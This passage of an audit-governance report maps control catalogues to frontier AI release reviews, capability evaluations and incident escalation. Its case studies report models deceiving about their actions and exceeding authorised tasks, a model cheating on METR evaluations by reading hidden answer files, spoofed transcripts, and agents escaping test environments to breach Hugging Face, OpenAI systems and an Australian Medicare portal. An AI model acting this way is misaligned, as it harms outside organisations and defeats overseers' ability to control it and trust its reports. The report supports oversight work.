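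The reviewers ought to have seen outside evidence too. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes pre-release tests of Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulations, the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra sometimes continued after reasoning that the action was out of bounds. In OpenAI's own test with decoy targets, Astra made no improper attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 56% of tests.

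These results do not contradict each other, because the tests were different. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and acknowledged that the model might have known it was in a simulation. But a reviewer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had a much more favorable view of how well Astra stays within its limits. The auditor should ask whether the release file included AISI's findings and how the reviewers interpreted them.

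On the approved version, OpenAI notes that its published results on Astra's exploit-writing reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration. This is sensible for measuring what the model can do, but a decision to release it to ordinary customers also needs tests of the configuration they receive. OpenAI reports such tests. In one, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards should stop some of the remaining 8.5%. An auditor would compare the filters and settings in those tests with the ones that went live on 3 September.

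The restriction on advanced cyber work continues after launch, but A.6.2.5 covers only whether it was in place on the first day. A later test would draw on BAI07's post-implementation review and compare the list of accounts with advanced access against the list of people OpenAI had approved. OpenAI also planned to widen access over time. Each widening changes who can use a dangerous capability, so it arguably needs its own approval. None of the catalogue entries makes this clear, because adding users is routine in ordinary software.

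*Path to Astra* does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, leadership's decision or the board committee's oversight. The framework gives the group, leadership and the committee roles in such a decision, and they may well have carried them out.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

Later the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less prone to "laziness",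 or giving up when a task gets hard, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

BAI07 fits this situation well, since the change fails its acceptance tests and the company does not promote it to production. Blocking the launch is also better evidence about the review than an approval would be. Nine approvals in a row could come from a careful committee or from one that never refuses, but blocking a launch that already had a planned date, with a developer conference coming up, suggests that the reviewers have authority.

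This is still only one case, and the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had recently disclosed several incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and its chief executive had just joined calls for slower development. Such pressure might lead a company to hold back a model it would otherwise have released, so an auditor would want to know whether the review would have reached the same decision without it.

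The main gap in the record is that the press accounts give no figure or written criterion for how often a model may exceed its authority. If OpenAI set the standard before the tests, the decision shows a control working as designed. If staff became uncomfortable only after seeing the results, their decision may have been excellent, but an auditor can learn little from it about what will happen next time. BAI07 is useful here because it calls for a company to agree on the criteria for passing when it plans the tests.

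It is also unclear whether OpenAI cancelled the release or delayed it. The press wrote that OpenAI had shelved or scrapped it. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. If the decision was a delay, the file should list what has to change before the model can come back. Without that list, the team could resubmit the same model a few months later to a more lenient committee.

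### What an outsider can check

An outsider can confirm from the order of the Astra announcements that OpenAI named the threshold and described its safeguards before it released the model. Some of the safeguards are also visible in use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may ask users to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. A researcher with an ordinary account could try harmless versions of forbidden requests and see what happens. This would test the product on only one day and with one account, and would not show who has advanced access.

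There is much less public evidence about the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, because outsiders cannot try a model that was never released. They have statements by the company and its employees, and can confirm that the October release did not happen. For both decisions, they would need OpenAI's files to see the required reports, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any dissent, and the name of the person who decided.

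Outsiders can test somewhat more under Anthropic's policy. They can check whether Risk Reports appear every three to six months, and whether an analysis accompanied each public release of a significantly more capable model. The policy also commits Anthropic to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. This is close to a test of operating effectiveness, although the reviewers will assess procedure and not the quality of the decisions. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing their findings.

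## Which fit the running of capability evaluations?

The release review relies on evaluation results, so an auditor who has checked the committee's sign-off still needs to know how far to trust those results. That is partly a scientific question. Suppose a developer gives its model a 200-question exam on laboratory methods to see whether it could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Virologists and evaluation researchers have to judge whether a high score means the model could help a person in a real laboratory, and they may well disagree. An auditor can leave that judgment to them and check the governance of the exam: whether staff chose it before they saw any results, gave it to the right version of the model, and kept all 200 answers.

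The catalogues don't cover the science of capability evaluations and shouldn't be expected to, but they could reasonably cover the governance. The two aren't always easy to separate. For example, an auditor can find out how many hours the evaluators spent trying to draw out an ability, but judging whether that was enough takes a specialist.

### Six objectives for an evaluation

| Control objective | COSO | COBIT 2019 | ISO/IEC 42001 Annex A |
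| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing starts, the company approves a list of evaluations that covers every danger named in its safety framework. | Principle 16: gives a heading only | BAI07.03, test plans: fits after rewording | A.6.2.4: fits after rewording |
| The evaluators test the version of the model that the company plans to release. | Principle 13: gives a heading only | BAI10, configuration: fits after rewording | A.6.2.4: gives a heading only |
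| The evaluators try hard enough to draw out what the model can do. | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The model cannot reach anything outside the test environment. | Principle 11: gives a heading only | BAI07.04, test environment: fits after rewording | A.10.2, division of responsibilities: gives a heading only |
| The company keeps every result and reports all of them to the people who decide. | Principle 13: fits after rewording | BAI07.05, acceptance tests: fits after rewording | A.6.2.8, event logs: gives a heading only |
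| The company evaluates the model again before a significant change takes effect. | Principle 9: fits after rewording | BAI07.05, acceptance tests: fits after rewording | A.6.2.4: gives a heading only |

COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 both help with the list of evaluations. COBIT's BAI07.03 calls for a test plan, approved by the relevant parties, that sets out roles and criteria for starting and finishing. Control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and Annex B adds that the plan should cover risks to individuals, groups and societies. COSO is less useful here because the "evaluations" in its principle 16 are mainly checks on the company's own controls.

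An approved list of evaluations can still omit a test that nobody has thought of. After Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. The missing test concerned behaviour rather than capability, but a list of capability evaluations can have the same kind of gap.

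Under COBIT's BAI10, a company records approved configurations and compares its live systems with them. An auditor would similarly compare the model version named in the evaluation record with the one on sale. It helps to test a less restricted version as well, because refusals reveal little about a model's knowledge. METR (2026) had access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, which apparently lacked some of the usual restrictions, for its evaluation.

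COSO is strongest on records. Under principle 13, as Emett and his colleagues apply it to generative AI, a company should store prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores, and identify known limitations. A researcher would need much the same material to repeat a capability evaluation. Control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires event logs while a system is in use and lets the company decide whether to keep them at other stages, so a developer could conform without logging its evaluations.

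It is harder to check that a company reported every evaluation result than that it kept every result. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor with inside access could compare the evaluation runs listed on the company's computers with those reported to the release committee, and ask about any that are missing.

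Outside evaluators may also lack full control over what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

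COSO's principle 9 comes close to what a developer needs for retesting. Emett and his colleagues list changes to a model's architecture, training data, prompts and safety filters, and want them to trigger re-evaluation "before, not after, they affect operations". An auditor would have to make two adjustments. The control objective should require the developer to run the tests again, because a company applying principle 9 might only update its risk assessment. It should also require the retest before anybody uses the changed model, including the developer's own staff, because a model can do damage before launch. Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which is outside Annex A, requires a new risk assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur, but not new tests.

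People will argue about which changes are significant. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR carried over its earlier conclusion about GPT-5 because it judged the new model an incremental improvement, with no changes relevant to the risks in its architecture, training incentives or access to tools. It also took a new measurement, which was in line with the trend. An auditor would do well to look for both a written reason and at least one new result that supports it. The auditor would still ask what evidence METR had about the training, since an outside evaluator depends on the developer for that.

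Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A developer could treat evaluation results the same way. A result might expire when the developer retrains the model or connects it to a new tool, and the release system could then reject the expired result.

### Looking for abilities nobody specified

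A.6.2.4 treats testing as verification and validation. The draft ISO/IEC 42119-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes verification as checking an AI system against its specification, and validation as checking whether it meets the needs of its users and of organisations.

Suppose a developer requires its new model to solve at least 80% of a set of programming tasks, and the model fails by solving only 70%. The team may suspect that the test understated the model's ability, and has good reason to investigate and run the test again.

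The same developer then tests whether the model can break into computer networks. Nobody specified this ability, and the company would rather the model didn't have it. The model succeeds at 10% of the tasks. It may be bad at network intrusion, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools and too little time. It may also have recognised the test and held back. (METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, though this doesn't show that it held back.) A high score would have shown that the model has the ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't.

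The developer also has a commercial reason to correct careless testing of programming skill, which makes the product look bad, but nobody has one to correct careless testing of network intrusion, which makes it look safe.

A developer could try to remove the mismatch by turning the danger into a specification, such as "The model cannot give an untrained person real help in attacking a hospital's computers." This is worth doing because it gives evaluators something definite to look for. But even a thousand failed attempts wouldn't prove the statement, since one success would disprove it. Formal methods, which the draft covers in about seven pages, can give mathematical proofs about some AI systems, but they need a precise statement to prove, and "real help" isn't precise. The draft's main text covers evaluation in at most a page, with further material on benchmarks and other measures in annexes.

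The draft does recognise that AI systems can show unanticipated behaviour and suggests using one set of results to generate further test cases. This would help with capability evaluations. If the model unexpectedly solves one hard intrusion task, the evaluators should write several more like it. Auditors can't yet use the draft as a published standard, though. It went back to its committee in October 2025 after a vote, and its catalogue entry still lists it as unpublished.

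Security testing offers a better precedent than verification. When a company hires people to look for flaws in its software, a report with no findings can mean either that the system is secure or that the testers made little effort. Customers therefore agree in advance on the testers' qualifications, their access and how many days they will work. An auditor could ask for similar records of a capability evaluation, including the number of attempts at each task and the tools the model had. The auditor could also ask whether more effort was still raising the score. If doubling the attempts raised it from 10% to 15%, the evaluators probably stopped too early.

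Emett and his colleagues also recommend hindsight analysis, in which a company compares a tool's forecasts with what later happened. An AI developer could compare its pre-release results with what customers and outside testers later got the same model to do. If outsiders keep finding abilities that its own evaluators missed, the evaluators aren't trying hard enough.

This evidence comes too late for the release itself, but it can still matter a good deal. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

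### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an auditor might have to work with even when the evaluators are competent and open about their methods. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR wanted to estimate this model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need for the task, not the time the model spends working.

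METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a method that the task forbids. For example, the model extracted the expected answer from hidden files. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
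| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems right because the model hasn't done the task, but it might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although skill at getting round restrictions is itself a worrying ability. Discarding such attempts avoids both problems but leaves METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide, from less than two working days to more than five working years.

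The choice also changes how the model compares with others. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. Under METR's standard method, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below this hypothetical threshold, though the interval just reaches it. Under either of the other methods, the estimate is above it. The developer announces that the model scored 11.3 hours and needs no further safeguards.

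An auditor can test much of this, including whether the company chose the scoring method before it saw the results, whether it had used the same method for earlier models, and whether the decision-makers saw all three figures and METR's warning about them. If they saw only "11.3 hours", the company failed the objective on reporting results, even though the figure was correct.

The auditor can't determine whether the model is above or below the threshold. The auditor can report only that the evaluation didn't settle the question and that the company acted as if it had. This finding is useful, and the auditor can make it without choosing between METR's scoring methods.

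METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, rather than on the time horizon. An auditor testing the conclusion would have to check who ran those benchmarks, on which version of the model, and whether the model cheated on them too.

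The argument from the trend is weaker, since one reason to test a new model is to see whether it departs from the trend. METR may well still be right, because a model that could fully automate AI research would probably have stood out on other benchmarks.

COSO's tolerance ranges don't help with the threshold decision, though they seem suited to such uncertain figures. A range of acceptable time horizons would only be another threshold, and the model could still fall on either side of it depending on the scoring.

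Ranges are more useful for judging whether an evaluation is good enough to rely on. A developer could decide in advance to accept a time horizon only if no more than 5% of attempts involve cheating and the highest estimate is no more than twice the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the developer would have to record "no valid result" instead of 11.3 hours. It would then have to test again or rely openly on other evidence.

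This would stop a company from treating a failed measurement as a reassuring result. It would work only if the company set the ranges before testing, and if "no valid result" didn't count as permission to go ahead. Emett and his colleagues don't discuss this use of tolerance ranges, so the auditor would have to propose it.

### When the test environment isn't sealed

COBIT's BAI07.04 calls for a secure test environment that represents the one in which the company will run the system. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Test Environment* has nearly the same wording for state government systems, an example of the ordinary software that the requirement suits. For such software, "secure" mostly means keeping outsiders away from the test data and faulty software away from live systems. But a capability evaluation has to contain a model that may be actively trying to escape.

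The two requirements also conflict. A test of hacking skill is more representative if the model has internet access, as a real attacker would, but it is safer without it. COBIT doesn't set a priority between them. Under BAI07.05, testing should also take place only inside the test environment. This rule is meant for testers, but an auditor could easily apply it to the model being tested.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how capability evaluations can go wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI (2026) says the test environment gave the models no direct internet access and that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

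A first escape through an unknown flaw might be bad luck, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

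By July, OpenAI had evidence that its test environment wasn't reliably sealed. Under BAI07.05, testers should consider security incidents that have happened since they wrote the test plan. If OpenAI had applied this after the May escape, it would at least have had to decide whether the plan was still safe. An auditor would look for a record of that decision and who made it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. An auditor should therefore word the objective so that "outside the test environment" includes the developer's own network.

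An auditor can't assume that the logs of such an incident are genuine. A secondary account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. If this is right, a developer needs evaluation records that the model can't write to. Principle 13's wording on stored information doesn't include this requirement, so the auditor would have to add it.

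OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted access to it. It also asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside review, but limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That limit was consistent with COSO's principle 16, which allows management to set the scope of a separate evaluation. But it excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most to an auditor. OpenAI covered some of the earlier activity in its own report.

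OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest in April, in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models didn't need an unknown flaw to get online, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access and a misconfiguration left the connection open. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

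The design was deficient because Anthropic relied largely on the environment's configuration and had no adequate process to verify it. A simple control would have been to try to reach a harmless outside address from the test machine before each evaluation and cancel the run if the attempt succeeded. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

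ISO's A.10.2 requires a company to divide responsibilities between itself and its partners, so an auditor could have asked which of the two companies was responsible for closing the connection. But A.10.2 covers every kind of responsibility in an AI system's life cycle and doesn't mention test environments, so the auditor would have had to think of the question without prompting from the control. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, a year before the first of these incidents.

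Anthropic's search also illustrates a familiar problem in auditing, that the records examined may be incomplete. The first search covered about 141,000 evaluation runs and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets this as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

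Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic can fairly reply that it looked for incidents without any complaint from the victims, but it did so only after another company's failure became public.

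In September it also withdrew part of its first explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures in which the models believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about the evidence they had. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly called the Hugging Face breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. A sealed environment would have stopped the Claude incidents whatever the models believed, but an auditor should be wary of closing a finding based on a company's first account.

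Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new controls. By default, cybersecurity evaluations should run without internet access, and staff or partners should verify this before each one. Each prompt should state what the model may and may not do, as an instruction, not a claim about the environment. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes beyond its scope. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them itself.

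These are much easier to audit than the words "secure test environment". An auditor could sample runs and check that each isolation test was recorded before the evaluation started. The auditor could also stage a harmless, supervised breach of scope to see whether the monitor stops the run. The auditor would need the right to inspect outside partners' records too, because a signed commitment doesn't show that anyone ran the check.

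## Which fit the escalation of safety concerns and incidents?

Escalation at a frontier developer can take three routes. An evaluator reports a threshold result to the people who decide on training and release. An employee takes a concern past a manager who has ignored or caused it. When an incident has effects outside the company, the company tells the authorities and whoever was affected.

These routes fail for different reasons. An evaluation lead may delay reporting a threshold result because she wants to rerun the test. An employee may keep quiet because his manager decides his bonus. A company may wait to tell a victim until it finishes its own investigation. An auditor therefore needs a separate control objective for each route. The time limits in this table are invented examples.

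| | Threshold result | Employee's concern | Incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A score above a capability threshold, or too uncertain to place below it | A worker's honest belief that something is unsafe or breaks the safety framework | A model affects people or systems outside the company without permission |
| Recipient | An executive who can stop the work | Someone outside the worker's reporting line, with access to the board | The affected organisation and the relevant authority |
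| Time limit | 24 hours | A reply within a month | 72 hours from discovery, even if facts are missing |
| Authority to act | Stop or restrict the model | Investigate and put the matter to the board | Send the notice without further approval |
| Record | Times of the result, the report and the decision, with reasons | The concern, the investigation and the reply, kept in confidence | Times of discovery, notice and acknowledgement |

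### How well the entries fit

| Route | COSO | COBIT 2019 | ISO/IEC 42001 Annex A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold result | Principles 2 and 17: fit after rewording | EDM03 and APO12: fit after rewording | A.3.2, roles: gives a heading only |
| Employee's concern | Principle 14: fits as written | EDM03: gives a heading only | A.3.3, reporting of concerns: fits as written |
| Incident | Principle 15: gives a heading only | DSS02 and DSS03: give a heading only | A.8.4, communication of incidents: fits after rewording |

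COBIT is strongest on escalating threshold results. Under EDM03, the board directs management to set up ways to respond quickly to changing risk and report it immediately to the right level. This reporting follows agreed principles on what to report, when, where and how. APO12 adds response plans with escalation routes. An auditor can replace "changing risk" with "threshold result" and ask to see the agreed principles.

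COSO's principle 17 is slightly harder to apply because it covers deficiencies in controls, and a model crossing a threshold isn't a deficiency if the evaluation detected it as intended. But the requirement to tell the people who can act, and the board where appropriate, still applies. Emett and his colleagues, applying principle 2 to generative AI, want oversight bodies that can challenge assumptions, request independent validation and direct corrective action. Such a body could follow up a threshold result, but if it meets only once a month, someone else must be told first.

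ISO/IEC 42001's A.3.3 is the best entry in the three catalogues for employees' concerns. It requires a process for reporting concerns about the company's role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. Annex B recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, access for contractors as well as employees, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. It also recommends timely escalation to management, but this helps little when the concern is about management. An auditor who uses NIST's crosswalk to find controls in the standard could easily overlook A.3.3, because the crosswalk's row on identifying incidents and sharing information omits it.

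A point of focus under COSO's principle 14 covers separate channels, such as whistleblower hotlines, for when the normal ones don't work. It fits AI safety without rewording but, like other points of focus, is optional. COBIT's EDM03 allows anyone to report a concern at any time but doesn't cover reprisals or bypassing a manager.

The entries on incidents fit less well than they appear to. Under COBIT's DSS02, a company classifies and logs incidents, ranks them by impact and urgency, and escalates the major ones. DSS03 deals with the underlying problem. Both suit a service desk restoring a crashed system. But when an agent breaks into somebody else's website, the developer's own service keeps running, so a service desk might rank the incident low. ISO/IEC 42001's A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents to users of the AI system, and an auditor would have to change "users" to "anyone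 affected" to cover the website's owner. COSO's Principle 15 covers communication with outsiders in general.

By these ratings, the catalogues fit escalation best, but only just. In five of the nine ratings, an auditor would not need to write a new objective, compared with six of 15 for the release review and eight of 18 for capability evaluations. If one of those five were rated more strictly, escalation would be level with evaluations. The better fit makes sense because banks and hospitals also have to handle incidents and complaints and report bad news to executives.

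But the ratings treat each objective as a whole. The catalogues give good guidance on whom to tell and what to record. They leave the company to decide how quickly to report, how severe an incident must be before it is escalated, and who can stop the work. For example, Emett and his colleagues tell companies to define who must learn of an incident "and how quickly", without suggesting a time limit.

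### What the law supplies

Recent rules on frontier AI fill some of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state and sets civil penalties for non-compliance. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

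| Rule | Kind of incident | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
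| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An auditor has to check when each reporting time limit starts. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the Californian limit as 15 days from the incident, but the enacted law sets it at 15 days from discovery. Under the EU Code, the time limit starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Reporting in stages suits companies that don't yet have all the facts, because the first report can be short.

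The EU Code's categories can also serve as a rough severity scale, while California's law has a single category with a high threshold. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly's analysis summarizes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last item is defined by the model's behavior and can apply when no one has been hurt.

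Outsiders will learn little from the Californian reports because the California Legislature exempted them from public records requests. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes an annual summary for the governor and legislature that combines the incidents and removes names. The State of California lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. The law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The government could therefore learn of a threshold result on an unreleased model even if no incident had occurred.

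California's law is more exact than the catalogues about employees' concerns. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A director accused in a report is not entitled to that briefing. But the channel is only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices something odd may have no right to use it. An auditor would do best to take the deadlines from the law and the wider range of people who can report from Annex B.

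The EU Code has companies remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and promise not to retaliate. New York's act has no equivalent channel.

None of these rules names a person who can stop the work. Signatories to the EU Code commit to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This implies that someone can stop the work, but each company decides who. The auditor would have to propose an objective, such as "The person on call can stop a run alone, and only a named senior manager can let it continue after an alert." Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. Under this rule, a named senior manager would have had to make that decision. False alarms would cost money because a stopped run leaves expensive chips idle, and without a written rule the person on call has to weigh that cost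 alone.

### Eighty-four days: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

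The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives the usual count of 84 days. (It combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. On either country's calendar alone, the gap is 83 days.)

| Part of the delay | Dates | Length | Entries that govern it |
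| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 18 June to 12 August | At most 55 days | COSO principle 16; COBIT DSS03; ISO A.6.2.6, monitoring |
| Internal escalation | From 12 August to an unknown date | With external notice, at least 29 days | COSO principles 14 and 17; COBIT EDM03 and APO12; ISO A.3.2 |
| External notice | From an unknown date to 10 September | Included above | COSO principle 15; ISO A.8.4 |

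Detection took most of the time. OpenAI's records contained the evidence, but the company found it only when it reviewed past training incidents after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That review resembles what DSS03 calls for, because it looks for the problem behind an incident and for other harm the problem has caused. The victim would not have found the breach any sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

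A legal deadline for notice would not have shortened these 55 days, because it starts only at discovery. It even gives a company a small incentive not to look for incidents. Detection therefore needs its own deadline, for example "The company reviews the logs of every agent run with internet access within 48 hours."

The other 29 days are harder to divide between internal escalation and external notice, because public accounts don't show when the news reached someone with the authority to notify Australia. If an executive heard on 13 August and then waited four weeks for more facts, internal escalation worked and external notice failed. If the security team didn't pass the news on until September, the failure was internal. An auditor with access to OpenAI's messages could quickly determine which happened.

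Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, which explains the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him saying that staff saw the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which explains why the email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day.

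Nobody there opened the email for about 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI can't be blamed for all of this, but a control objective on notification should require the company to get an acknowledgement from someone who can act, not just send an email.

Services Australia also rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating was fair if the scale measures only damage, since the portal held non-sensitive statistics. But an AI agent that had been asked only to do research had got past repeated blocks and into a government server. Both organisations needed a second scale for the model's conduct, and a high rating on either scale should be enough to escalate an incident to the top of the organisation. DSS02 allows such a scale but doesn't require one.

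Counted from 12 August, New York's limit would have expired on 15 August, the EU Code's limit for serious cybersecurity breaches on 17 August, and California's on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email after all three dates. However, New York's act was not yet in force, and the breach probably doesn't meet California's definition, since nobody died or was injured and the model deceived no one at OpenAI, as far as anyone has reported. It is arguable whether the breach was "serious" enough for the EU Code. More importantly, reports under these rules go to authorities in California, New York and the EU, so none of the rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

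The catalogues would not have required an earlier email either. A company could have a communication plan under A.8.4, an oversight committee under principle 2 and incident categories under DSS02, and still send the same message on the same day.

Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected parties even before it fully understands an incident, and monitors models in real time during tests. KBC reports that OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is a big improvement, but it is only one case, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

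Australia plans to introduce legislation next year that will require AI companies to report breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The underlying recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is more cautious, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". For now, companies decide whether to report breaches.

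### What the developers promise

Six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The Medicare breach apparently wasn't among them. Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams, who investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists target times of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed time for complex cases. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party are treated as complex, with an initial notice "as soon as possible".

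The fixed limits therefore apply to the cases that matter least to outsiders. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for taking longer over the others, since publishing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. But that doesn't justify delaying a private message to the website's owner. Kwon's promise of immediate notice addresses this, and an auditor would want it in writing with a deadline in hours.

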